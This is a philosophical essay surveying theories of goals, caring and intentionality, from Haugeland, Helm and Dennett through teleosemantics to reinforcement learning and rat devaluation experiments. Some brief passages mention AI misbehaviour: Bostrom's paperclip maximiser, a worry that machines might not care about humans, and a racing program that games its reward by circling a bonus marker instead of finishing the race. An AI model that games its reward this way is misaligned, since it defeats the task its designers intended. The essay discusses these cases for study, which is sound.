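McCarthy assumes that machines can have goals, so he gives no argument for constitutive separation. But his view of the subject explains why an engineer might not be troubled by Haugeland. On that view, the engineer has solved the problem if the machine chooses the right German word. McCarthy also writes in his notes that someone who refuses to call a machine intelligent when it can pass for a person must be using a non-empirical criterion.

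### What language models do to the argument

When Haugeland was writing, programs struggled with sentences like the one about the wet raincoat. Lemelin grants that language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, now appear to meet the conditions of the first three holisms. When someone asked ChatGPT about the raincoat sentence, it replied that the raincoat was wet, and that the sentence would be confusing if "it" meant the bathtub. Researchers used to test programs' common sense with sentences that contain ambiguous pronouns, and some of them, including the sceptics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, now concede that language models have defeated the test.

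A model that could do this would be unlikely to choose "stupid" for the woman with the rat. People have written a great deal about embarrassing incidents, and a system can learn from that writing which incidents are embarrassing and how people describe them. Dreyfus and Haugeland might say that the models get their sense of relevance from writers who did care. That is plausible, but they would then have to give up the claim that a system must care before it can pick out what is relevant. If we read Haugeland as predicting that indifferent machines would fail to translate such stories, language models are strong evidence against his prediction.

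Lemelin reads him as claiming something about what understanding is. On an "additive" view, people and machines share the same basic ability to interpret text, and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. Lemelin prefers a "transformative" view, adapted from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, on which caring changes the ability itself. On this view, a person and a language model that give the same answers are exercising different capacities. Lemelin denies that the two are alike in the way that birds and aeroplanes both fly.

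He draws on Heidegger to explain what caring involves. Heidegger held that people inherit a past they didn't choose, are absorbed in the present, and understand themselves by what they might become. A biologist who studies cell division cares about getting it right partly because her work is part of who she is and hopes to be. Haugeland later explained giving a damn as taking responsibility. In the interview with Pagondiotis and Haugeland, he argues that someone who didn't care about conflicts between theory and observation could not be a scientist. A scientist usually tries to resolve them, but occasionally she has to consider giving up the whole theory. He also says that people can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program.

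A program could look for conflicts between a theory and the data, and discard the theory if it found too many. Lemelin would presumably say that the program has nothing at stake, while the biologist could lose her profession and her sense of herself. That is a real difference, but he doesn't describe any mistake the program would make because of it. Without one, it is hard to see why we should say the program lacks understanding and not just a stake. He also gives little evidence that language models don't care, beyond pointing to their indifference to the consequences of what they write. His version therefore defends Haugeland's view against the success of language models only by giving up the test that made the original essay so interesting.

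Other recent work treats understanding as something a system can have in part. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three tiers of understanding and argue that research into the inner workings of language models makes it increasingly hard to maintain that they only imitate. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, write that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Neither claim requires that anything matter to the models.

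Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for care in conversation instead. Cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, which is a form of respect, and we owe respect to those who respect us. Since we don't owe language models this respect, Almotahari concludes, they aren't cooperative speakers. Someone who thought the models did care would say that we do owe them respect, so the argument is most persuasive to people who already doubt that models care. It also allows that a model could understand a question perfectly well without caring about the person who asked it.

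*AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a July 2026 post by a former student of Dreyfus, discusses Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is very good at finding ways to do this, but cannot ask whether paperclips are worth making. The post identifies this indifference as the problem in the story. But if we can foresee that the machine will turn whatever it can into paperclips, we are predicting its behaviour from its goal without supposing that paperclips matter to it. The story therefore illustrates predictive separation, though it also shows why we might want machines to care about something. The post also reports the worry that machines able to care might not care about us.

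### Wanting and caring

Haugeland used the phrase "giving a damn" without analyzing it much. Harry Frankfurt gave an analysis of caring in "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982) and later essays. He thought that to care about something is to guide oneself by it over time and to be vulnerable to what happens to it, so that one gains when it does well and loses when it is harmed. A person who cares about something also wants their desire for it to last. If a man wants an ice cream on a hot afternoon and the desire passes before he reaches the shop, he has no reason to regret losing it. But a woman who cares about her garden would be troubled to notice that she no longer minded whether it lived, and she might try to revive her interest.

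On this account, caring about something differs from wanting it strongly, since the man might be desperate for the ice cream without caring about it. It also differs from judging something to be good, because someone can think chess is a fine game and not care about it. It follows that people can have goals they don't care about, such as walking to the shop for an ice cream. This doesn't establish constitutive separation, because the ice cream may still matter to the man in another way, by being pleasant.

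Frankfurt's standard is too high for most animals, since he thinks only persons reflect on what moves them. Haugeland's later standard, which requires a readiness to give up one's whole way of making sense of things, seems to exclude animals as well. But Taylor says things have significance for animals, so we need some account of how things could matter to a dog.

### The computer and the dog

In *Emotional Reason* (2001), the philosopher Bennett Helm compared a chess-playing computer with a dog that wants to leave the house. According to Vierkant's 2005 review of the book, Helm allows that the computer can pursue its goals rationally but holds that only the dog really desires anything, because it values the fresh air. Helm says that going out has import for the dog.

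Michael Smith's account of desire cannot capture this difference because, as Helm points out, a chess computer also has states that the world has to fit, and it chooses suitable means to satisfy them. Helm's view is close to the guise of the good, except that the dog's sense of worth is emotional and doesn't require a judgement.

Helm defines import as being worthy of attention and action. If having a clean house has import to me, I will usually notice when it gets dirty, and I will be ready to do something about it. It wouldn't make sense to say that a clean house mattered to me if I hardly ever noticed the dirt.

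We notice such things mainly through our emotions. Suppose Helm's children track mud into the house and he gets angry. In his terms, the children are the *target* of his anger. To be angry at someone is to evaluate them as offensive, and offensiveness is anger's *formal object*. The clean house is the *focus*, the thing that matters to him and explains why muddy shoes are offensive. His anger makes sense only if he cares about a clean house and the children are at fault, which they would not be if someone else had brought in the mud.

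One emotion also commits him to others with the same focus. If he is angry about the mud, he ought to worry about whether he can clean it up before his dinner guests arrive, and to feel relieved if he does or embarrassed if he doesn't. We can extend this to the dog, which gets excited when it hears its lead, droops when its owner sits down again, and jumps about when the door opens. Going out is the focus of all these reactions. According to Helm, for something to have import just is for it to be the focus of a pattern like this, together with the desires and judgements that fit it.

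Helm contrasts his account with two theories that tie emotion more closely to the body. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio treats emotions as signals of how well the body is running, which Helm finds too narrow because not everything worthwhile to us is biological. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds inner markers that in effect prompt more or less of an emotion. Helm replies that such a marker makes a response more or less likely but doesn't give the agent a reason for it. If Helm is right, training a chess program by rewarding its wins would not by itself make winning matter to it.

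### Is import circular?

Helm says that an emotion makes sense only if its focus has import, and that import consists in a pattern of emotions. This looks circular. For example, anger at mud is appropriate because a clean house matters, and a clean house matters because of emotions such as that anger.

Frankfurt can avoid the circle because he thinks things become important to us through our caring about them, but this makes it harder to see how someone's caring could be a mistake. Helm finds a similar fault in Prinz, who says that representing something as valued is enough to make it valued. According to Vierkant, Helm's own answer is that neither emotion nor import comes first, and that we have to understand them together. Helm later treats responsibility the same way, holding that people are fitting targets of attitudes like resentment partly because they are responsible agents, and vice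 versa.

One way to test whether the circle is vicious is to check whether we can use the account to show that an emotion is unwarranted. A man might shout at his children about the mud, though he has never noticed dirt before and doesn't mind it the next day. His anger doesn't fit any wider pattern, so we can say that it was unwarranted, and perhaps that he was really upset about something else. We can conclude this from his other reactions without first knowing whether a clean house mattered to him, so the circle seems harmless in his case. Similarly, the rules of a language depend on how people speak, yet a single speaker can still get a word wrong.

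However, we could use the pattern only because we already knew the man had emotions. Suppose engineers give a chess program states that respond to threats against its king. These states direct its search to the threat, lead to something like relief when the threat passes, and change in strength if they don't fit the rest of the pattern. If Helm says they aren't emotions because the program doesn't feel anything, then feeling, rather than the pattern, separates the program from the dog. If he says they are emotions, the engineers have made checkmate matter to the program. Either answer may be right, but we can't determine which from the definition of import. The definition is much better for explaining what a dog's caring consists of than for deciding whether a new kind of system cares.

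Vierkant raises a related doubt about objectivity. Helm wants us to be able to discover what is worth caring about, and criticises other philosophers for relying on coherence. Yet his only test of whether an emotion is correct seems to be whether it coheres with the agent's other emotions and judgements. A man whose hopes, fears and judgements were all about his collection of bottle tops would pass that test. This is a problem for Helm's theory of value, but not for his account of significance, because we can agree that the bottle tops matter to the collector without deciding whether they should.

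Vierkant also complains that Helm ignores realists about mental content, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske. Realists hold that beliefs and desires are real inner states with definite contents, and they try to explain those contents in terms of things like causes or information. If they succeed, a state inside the chess computer might really be about checkmate and really cause its moves, whether or not checkmate has import for the computer. Helm's later chapter on emotion and motivation does discuss Prinz, who builds on Dretske, but its main objection is to Prinz's account of value, not his account of content.

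Helm could accept most of what the realists say. He already describes the computer as directed towards goals, so he can allow constitutive separation for goals in that sense and deny it for desires. But a realist would ask why the dog's desire isn't just a goal of the same kind with import added. Helm's answer is that we assess a desire by whether its object is worth pursuing, so a state we couldn't assess in this way isn't a desire. The realist can agree about the word "desire" and still hold that we can say what the dog is after, and predict that it will run to the door, before we ask whether the fresh air is worth anything to it.

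## From 1971: goals attributed by an interpreter or fixed by a function

We usually decide what a dog is after by watching it, without examining its brain. In "Intentional Systems" (1971), Dennett defended attributing goals this way to predict anything complicated enough to make this useful, including a chess computer. He later claimed that any system we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them. Other philosophers wanted goals to depend less on an interpreter, so they looked for something about the system itself, usually in its past, that determines what its states are about.

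### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but she would never finish the calculation. She could instead take the design stance and assume that the computer will do what it was programmed to do, as we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set, whatever it has inside. But a good chess program considers far too many positions for anyone to follow by hand. Her best option is the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then she works out the best move and expects the computer to make it.

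Dennett set out the procedure more fully in "True Believers" (1981). We treat the system as rational and work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had a chance to notice, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. We then predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires, given those beliefs. Suppose a hungry mouse has smelled cheese behind a bread bin and seen a cat asleep in the middle of the kitchen. It ought to believe that the cheese is behind the bin and that the middle of the floor is dangerous, and it ought to want to eat and stay alive. So we expect it to go round by the wall to reach the cheese.

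To decide what the mouse ought to want, we used the fact that food and safety are good for it, as Dennett recommends. He starts from desires for such things as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be good for it. Prediction still doesn't need significance, because we get the chess computer's goal from its designers and the rest of the procedure is the same. What is good for a system is useful evidence about its goals, but predictive separation requires only that we can set that evidence aside once we know the goals.

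### Real patterns

Critics accused Dennett of treating goals as useful fictions. He answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing every item, and that the pattern needn't be perfect. Suppose a mouse comes to a fork 1,000 times, turning each way about equally often, and we already have a record of where the food was. Listing its turns takes 1,000 bits, one for each. If it went to the food 950 times, we can write "it goes to the food" and list the 50 exceptions. An efficient code needs

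−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

bits for each turn, or about 290 in all, plus a few for the rule. If the mouse had gone to the food only half the time, the rule would save nothing. Whether there is a saving depends on the mouse, so an observer can't just make the pattern up. However, two observers might find different rules with different exceptions, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no further fact about which of them has found the mouse's true goals.

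A rule that fits past behaviour may not fit future behaviour. In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called the stance insufficient for AI alignment. To expect a system to pursue the same goal in an untested situation, we need a reason to think the pattern will continue, and that reason may have to come from how the system works inside.

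### When one mechanism covers every case

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that a goal explanation is legitimate only if it brings together cases that no single mechanistic account covers. He calls this the unity condition, and explaining a thermostat's behaviour by a goal fails it. We can say that the thermostat does what it thinks will keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but a single mechanism, a switch that closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, explains exactly the same behaviour. Bennett thinks we can learn something from taking the intentional stance towards a thermostat, but he argues that we should reject the goal explanation as false.

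A hunting animal meets the condition. It may run, dig, swim or keep still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. These episodes are alike in that the animal had evidence that its action would get it food. So we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how. The condition comes in degrees, because a pattern may depend on two mechanisms or on thousands.

Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when a scientist discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replies that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still catch them intentionally. Bennett accepts this if many different clues can prompt the one movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement,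 he thinks we have little inclination to say that the creature is pursuing a goal. He expects people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they find that a simple link between a fly's position and a chameleon's tongue explains every catch.

Bennett's test can also help identify which goal an animal has. When a vervet monkey gives the leopard alarm, it may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it sometimes calls when it can see that they are all in trees already, the first goal doesn't explain those calls.

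The test does not depend on whether food matters to the animal. A chess program might well pass, since its moves seem to have nothing in common except that they help it win. The unity condition therefore explains why we hesitate to attribute goals to thermostats, but it gives us no reason to deny goals to every machine.

### A thirsty lawn and a coin in Panama

The philosopher John Searle thought Dennett had missed the difference between having a goal and merely behaving as if one had it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compares a thirsty person with a thirsty lawn. Philosophers call a state's being about something its "intentionality", and the person's thirst has this intrinsically. The lawn has only as-if intentionality, which Searle doesn't count as intentionality at all. He adds that a French sentence about thirst has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from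 the people who use it. He argues that if behaving as if one had a goal were enough for having it, water would want to reach the bottom of a hill.

Searle thinks a state has intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so. This links a state's content more closely to its significance for the person who has it, since conscious thirst presumably matters to the person who feels it. However, someone can be conscious that today is Tuesday without caring about it.

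Dennett had already attacked the idea of intrinsic intentionality in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He describes an American vending machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts the machine into Q, that is an error. Suppose the owner then moves the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as quarters. Q now correctly registers quarter-balboas, and it is an error when an American quarter triggers it. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what Q is about must depend on what people use the machine for and how it came to be there.

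Searle could agree, since the machine's intentionality is derived. But Dennett thinks ours is derived too. Natural selection built our brains for certain jobs in certain surroundings, and he thinks our states get their content from those jobs, much as Q gets its content from its job in Panama. If he is right, derived intentionality has no intrinsic source.

The comparison fails in one respect, because natural selection, unlike the owner in Panama, has no intentions. A commenter on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, distinguishes original intentionality, which no other intentionality brought about, from intrinsic intentionality, which doesn't depend on interpretation. Content that comes from natural selection could meet both definitions. So Dennett may have shown that a state's inner nature doesn't fix its content, but he hasn't shown that people's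 goals are derived the way a thermostat's are.

Bennett also objects that a vending machine never does anything because it "thinks" doing so will get it a coin. Q is more like a perception than a desire, so a theory of goals needs more than the example provides.

### How content can explain behaviour

When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness of the note explain why, and the meaning of the words is irrelevant. The philosopher Fred Dretske worried that mental states might be like this. The electrical properties of a desire for water could move someone's arm, and what the desire is for might make no difference.

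His answer in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) was to separate two kinds of cause. A triggering cause explains why a movement happens now, while a structuring cause explains why a certain inner state produces that movement at all. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that enters a certain visual state when it sees red pellets. The bird pecks at various things, finds the pellets palatable, and learns to peck when it is in that state. The next pellet triggers the state, and the state triggers a peck. But the state came to control pecking because it indicated red pellets, so what it indicates helps to explain why the bird pecks. Dretske says that the state now has the function of indicating red pellets, which means the bird has made a mistake if a red bead triggers it.

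Dretske's explanation depends on the pellets rewarding the bird, but the reward only has to strengthen the connection between state and peck, whether or not the bird enjoys eating.

Ruth Millikan based content on a broader idea of function in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its ancestors did that helps to explain why things of its type still exist. Hearts make a noise and pump blood, but we have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. A heart too weak to pump still has that function, so we can say it is failing. Things can also have a function they rarely perform, as sperm do, since hardly any fertilise an egg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most theories in this family, known as teleosemantics, appeal to natural selection or some similar process.

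Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general rule for what a state represents. Suppose a state R leads part of an animal, the state's "consumer", to produce behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve E. Then R represents C, the condition in which B will bring about E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain call. Looking up helps them survive if there is an eagle overhead, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

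Papineau treats desires as consumers with purposes of their own. The purpose of thirst is to get water into the body, and thirst has fulfilled it even if the stomach then fails to absorb the water. The content of a desire is therefore the effect it is supposed to produce. This deals with the problem that missing keys posed for the feedback theory, because a desire's purpose can be an effect that never happens. It also gives animals original goals, since nobody assigned thirst its purpose.

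### A fly, some food or a speck

A frog flicks out its tongue at passing flies, but also at small pellets. If the brain state that controls the tongue means "speck", the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet. If the state means "fly", the frog is wrong about a pellet but right about a poisonous fly. If it means "food", the frog is wrong about both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that teleosemantics can't determine which meaning is correct, because we could equally well say that the frog evolved to respond to specks, to flies or to food.

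Papineau first rules out "speck", because catching specks of dirt never helped a frog's ancestors to reproduce. But catching a fly doesn't help either unless the frog swallows and digests it, so the state might mean "food", or even "something that will help me reproduce". A desire for one of these things would settle which meaning is right, but frogs don't seem to have a central system in which beliefs help satisfy desires. Separate channels guide them in catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities but leave another intact.

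Papineau instead asks what the prey-catching system in particular is supposed to do. If the frog catches a fly and can't digest it, the fault lies in its stomach. The prey-catching system has done its job as soon as it catches a fly, so the state means "fly". Karen Neander, from whom Papineau takes the idea of a specific function, concluded that it means "small, black thing". According to Papineau, she assumed that nothing in a healthy frog can malfunction just because a speck of mud flies past. In 2003 Papineau himself had argued that the question of what the state means had no determinate answer.

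"Speck" is the best answer for predicting what the frog will do, since it correctly implies that the frog will snap at pellets. But an explanation of why frogs have this reflex needs to mention food. Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu show that the content that comes from an animal's history isn't always the content that best predicts its behaviour. Kimu are drawn to red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from their predators, the snorf. If a kimu has no other use for its response to red, Papineau is willing to say that the state means something like "free of snorf". Yet we should expect a kimu to approach a red lamp even if it is next to a snorf.

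### Learning from mistakes

Buckner (2022) argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that Dretske's version faces a dilemma. If a state indicates flies only when a fly is present every time the state occurs during learning, then the animal can't make mistakes while it learns, but real animals do. If a looser connection is enough, the state also indicates prey and moving specks to some extent, and Fodor's problem remains.

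Buckner bases content on how an animal learns. Some animals make predictions, notice when these fail, and revise their representations. On his view, such a representation's content is whatever it would probably come to indicate better if the animal revised it in this way. Buckner's three-year-old daughter once saw a tiger at the zoo and exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" He thinks her idea already meant *cat*, because she was bound to learn the difference. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets, however many it catches, has no content of this kind.

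The theory is useful partly because it suggests experiments. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but sceptics said they might only be responding to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) trained ravens to watch through a peephole as an experimenter hid food, and to steal it afterwards. The ravens then hid their own food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when they could see another bird watching, although there was no gaze to follow. This supports the view that ravens represent seeing, though it doesn't convince every sceptic.

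Buckner's theory also explains the experiment with the mouse in the kitchen. If the mouse learns to ignore wax that smells of cheese, it was probably seeking food all along. To find this out, we need to know how the mouse corrects its mistakes, but not whether it minds making them.

### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body disintegrates, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and seems to recognise Davidson's friends. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's and Dretske's theories his states have no functions and he doesn't want to go home. We could still predict that he will go there by assuming he has Davidson's goals.

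Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. Demski reports that Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O, which we can't refute by imagining a different liquid that behaves just like water. That is a fair defense of a scientific theory about actual animals, but it is less persuasive about goals, because we would surely offer Swampman a drink if he asked for one, even if we knew where he came from.

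Buckner requires the learning system to be "properly functioning", and he builds his contents out of simpler ones that come from evolution or earlier learning. Unless he can explain proper functioning and these simpler contents without history, Swampman remains a problem for him, even though Swampman's brain can correct its mistakes from the start.

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever someone or something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A town carries as much information about an accurate map as the map carries about the town, but the map is about the town because the mapmaker adjusts the map to fit. Demski (2023) applies a related idea to agents in *Meaning & Agency*, as part of a formal sketch of the intentional stance. He suggests that we see something as an agent when it is better than us at doing something. We then endorse its reasoning, in the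 sense that we would adopt its conclusions if we knew them, at least as a way of achieving its goals. We see meaning when the goal is accuracy. An observer can make these judgements without asking whether anything matters to the agent.

Demski responds to Swampman by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". A thing is optimised in the historical sense if some process actually optimised it, and in the structural sense if we can predict its features well by supposing that they serve a purpose. Swampman's thoughts have meaning in the structural sense, but so do atoms of gas that drift by chance into the shape "1+1=2". In the historical sense, neither the gas nor Swampman's first thoughts have meaning. But Demski points out that Swampman's brain would start to correct his beliefs as he looked around, so they might soon acquire meaning, whereas the gas would disperse. He sees little need to choose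 between the two senses, and suspects that the distinction between original and derived intentionality is "chasing a ghost".

James Diacoumis, a reader of the post, suggests a compromise in which a state has content only if one part of a system produces it and another part uses it. Swampman has such parts and the gas does not, so we can tell them apart without considering their histories. Diacoumis acknowledges that several parts of a brain might use the same state in different ways, and that without history it is harder to say which use determines its content.

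### Functions without anything at stake

Functions give goals content and a standard of error, which the feedback theory struggled to provide, but having a function may not make anything matter to the thing that has it. Butlin points out that a heart can work well or badly without being an agent. The philosopher Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that even clay crystals could undergo a kind of natural selection if some shapes spread better than others. Those shapes would then persist because of their effects, although nothing is good or bad for a crystal.

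A defender of teleosemantics could answer that functions in living things always involve some benefit, because natural selection favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce. But the benefit may go to relatives. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, even though her sting has done what it evolved to do. Conversely, if Swampman burned his hand, the pain would presumably matter to him straight away, before any of his states had acquired a function. Having functions therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for things to matter to an agent.

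One response is to find a source for functions other than natural selection. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) argues that natural selection is a statistical summary of what happens in populations, not a cause of it, so it can't give states their purposes. The paper looks for those purposes instead in the way individual organisms adapt to their circumstances. Theories that ground function in self-maintenance take a similar approach.

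### Whether training counts as selection

Both natural selection and training preserve features because of their effects, although selection changes a population and training changes a single neural network. Butlin concludes that training can give functions to parts of a machine, but he denies that this is always enough to give the machine a goal.

His example is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compares the network's answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the network. A pattern of activity that occurs with pictures of pandas comes to produce the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions for agency, just as the pecking bird does. But Butlin thinks it has only the function of classifying pictures and pursues nothing. Its answers don't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give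 one answer in order to bring about a better situation later.

Reinforcement learning does allow this. A program learning a video game receives points as rewards, and what it does affects what it sees next. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*, and adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

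where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state, and *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that turning left earns 1 point and ends the game, while turning right earns no points and leads to a room where opening a chest earns 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. When it first opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it turns right, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25. The program now favours turning right, even though that move earns no points itself, because the estimate for turning left can never exceed 1.

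Butlin holds that a system has goals only if it has learned to act in ways that lead to later rewards, through a process sensitive to how its actions affect what happens next. The video-game program qualifies, whether or not points matter to it, so his account supports constitutive separation. Surprisingly, his account also implies that a chess program that only searches ahead, using rules and values its programmers gave it, would have no goals however well it played, because it had learned nothing.

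Butlin also considers training a second program, in the way AlexNet was trained, to copy the moves of a successful player. He says the copy would have no goals even if it behaved identically, and that the original player would keep its goals even if engineers stopped it from learning any more. So two programs that can no longer change, and make the same move in every situation, can differ in whether they have a goal. As with Swampman, this difference can't help us predict anything, but it helps explain why each program makes its moves. For example, the player turns right because doing so led to points, while the copy turns right because the player did.

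*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that to find an AI system's function, we should look at what people use it for rather than how it was trained. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is the chatbot's function, even if training only taught it to predict the next word. The function of a part of the system is whatever it contributes to that use, even if the engineers don't know about it. The abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which resists seawater because of minerals the Romans knew nothing about. It also argues that researchers who study the inside of a network mostly want to know how its parts help or hinder the work we want it to do.

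On this view, moving a chatbot to a new job can change what its states represent, just as moving the vending machine to Panama changed what Q was about. The view may suit an engineer who wants to repair the system, but it is less helpful if the system pursues a goal nobody intended. For example, a racing program might learn to circle a bonus marker forever because this earns more points than finishing the race. We can tell from its intended use that it is malfunctioning, but we have to look at its rewards to see why it keeps circling.

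## From 1981: experiments that separate pursuing an outcome from valuing it

A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may be pressing out of a habit formed by past rewards. For much of the twentieth century psychologists favoured the second explanation, which goes back to Edward Thorndike. He watched cats escape from boxes and concluded that a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On this view, the rat presses because pressing led to food in the past, and it needn't expect any food when it presses again.

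Edward Tolman thought that rats have expectations. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes an experiment from his laboratory in which rats ran through a maze nine times and found bran mash at the end. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than rats that had only found seeds. This suggests disappointment, although the new food might itself have changed the connection between the maze and running. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to keep the food the same and change only how much the rat values it.

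### Spoiling the reward

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, every press earned a pellet until each rat had 50, then about one press in nine did until it had 50 more, so each rat pressed roughly 500 times. Then, away from the lever, one group ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. A control group received the pellets and injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the controls.

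Adams and Dickinson then gave both groups the lever again but delivered no pellets, and the rats that had been ill after eating pellets pressed less. Because no pellets arrived, their nasty taste could not have punished the pressing. The natural explanation is that these rats knew that pressing brings pellets and no longer wanted them. Rats pressing only out of habit would have pressed as often as the controls, because illness had never followed a press.

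Psychologists therefore call an action goal-directed if it depends both on the connection between the action and its outcome and on the outcome's current value. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested this more strictly by giving each rat two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One earned sugar solution and the other pellets. Colwill and Rescorla then paired one food with illness. The rats cut down on the action that had earned that food but carried on with the other, so the illness hadn't just made them listless.

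A forecaster who knew that these rats press levers to get pellets would have predicted the test result wrongly unless he also knew that they had come to dislike pellets. This is compatible with predictive separation, because he only has to lower the value of pellets in his model of the rat. A delivery robot that plans its own routes would also stop driving to a shop if someone set the shop's value in its memory to zero. Devaluation, as psychologists call the procedure, shows whether behaviour depends on the present value of an outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome matters to the agent pursuing it.

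### Working for food one would refuse

In 1982 Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500 before he made the pellets repellent. In a test without pellets, the rats with less training pressed less than their controls, while those with more training pressed about as much as theirs. When presses earned pellets again, both groups cut down. So the heavily trained rats disliked the pellets too, but during the test they had kept pressing for food they didn't want. Nobody could have told from watching the rats during training that only one group would press less in the test.

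Repetition doesn't seem to be the only cause. Nelson describes another group that received most of its pellets free, with the lever out of reach, and made only about 500 presses. These rats also kept pressing after the pellets had become repellent, but rats that made as many presses and got fewer free pellets did not. Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards, and found that even after long practice, the rats performed an action less once its reward had been devalued. It is unclear how much training it takes to turn an action into a habit, or whether training always does.

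### What a drink is worth on a full stomach

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that rats often stay interested in a lever that delivers a drink even after drinking their fill, unless they have already had that drink when they weren't thirsty. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, reported two experiments with 16 rats each. For six days the rats alternated between going 22.5 hours without water and having as much as they liked. Half tasted a flavoured sugary drink on their thirsty days and half on their sated days. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for that drink. Before the final test, half of each group could drink water freely and half stayed thirsty. The lever delivered nothing during the test. The table combines the two experiments, so there are eight rats in each row.

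| State when the rats tasted the drink before training | State at the test | Presses, as a percentage of presses in the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Sated | Sated | 40% |
| Thirsty | Sated | 107% |
| Sated | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

The rats in the top two rows had the same training and were equally full of water at the test. They differed only in whether they had ever tasted the drink while full of water. The rats that had never done so pressed as if they were still thirsty.

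These numbers are rough. The statistical test compared the top row with the other three together, and much of the difference comes from the 107%. Rats that were thirsty throughout fell to 53%, which isn't far above 40%. A further experiment with 36 rats is more convincing because each rat served as its own comparison. The rats learned to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. They had tasted one of the drinks while thirsty and the other while sated. When sated again, they did less of the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while sated.

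Balleine had earlier found the same thing with hunger and food pellets. He and Dickinson call the process incentive learning. They infer that a change in the body's needs doesn't directly change the value of a distant reward, and that the animal has to learn through direct contact what the food is worth in its new state. Dennett advised starting from desires for whatever is good for a system. That would lead us to expect less pressing from the rats in the second row, because they didn't need a drink. Their history of what they had tasted and when is a better guide, and we could use it to predict their behaviour even if we had no view on how the drink felt to them.

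### Near rewards and distant ones

The same process seems to explain the illness experiments. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier studies in which thirsty rats earned sucrose in a single session and became ill straight afterwards. These rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Illness seems to leave a hidden aversion, which the animal discovers when it next eats the food. Adams and Dickinson's rats had several pairings of food with illness, so they could have discovered the aversion during the procedure.

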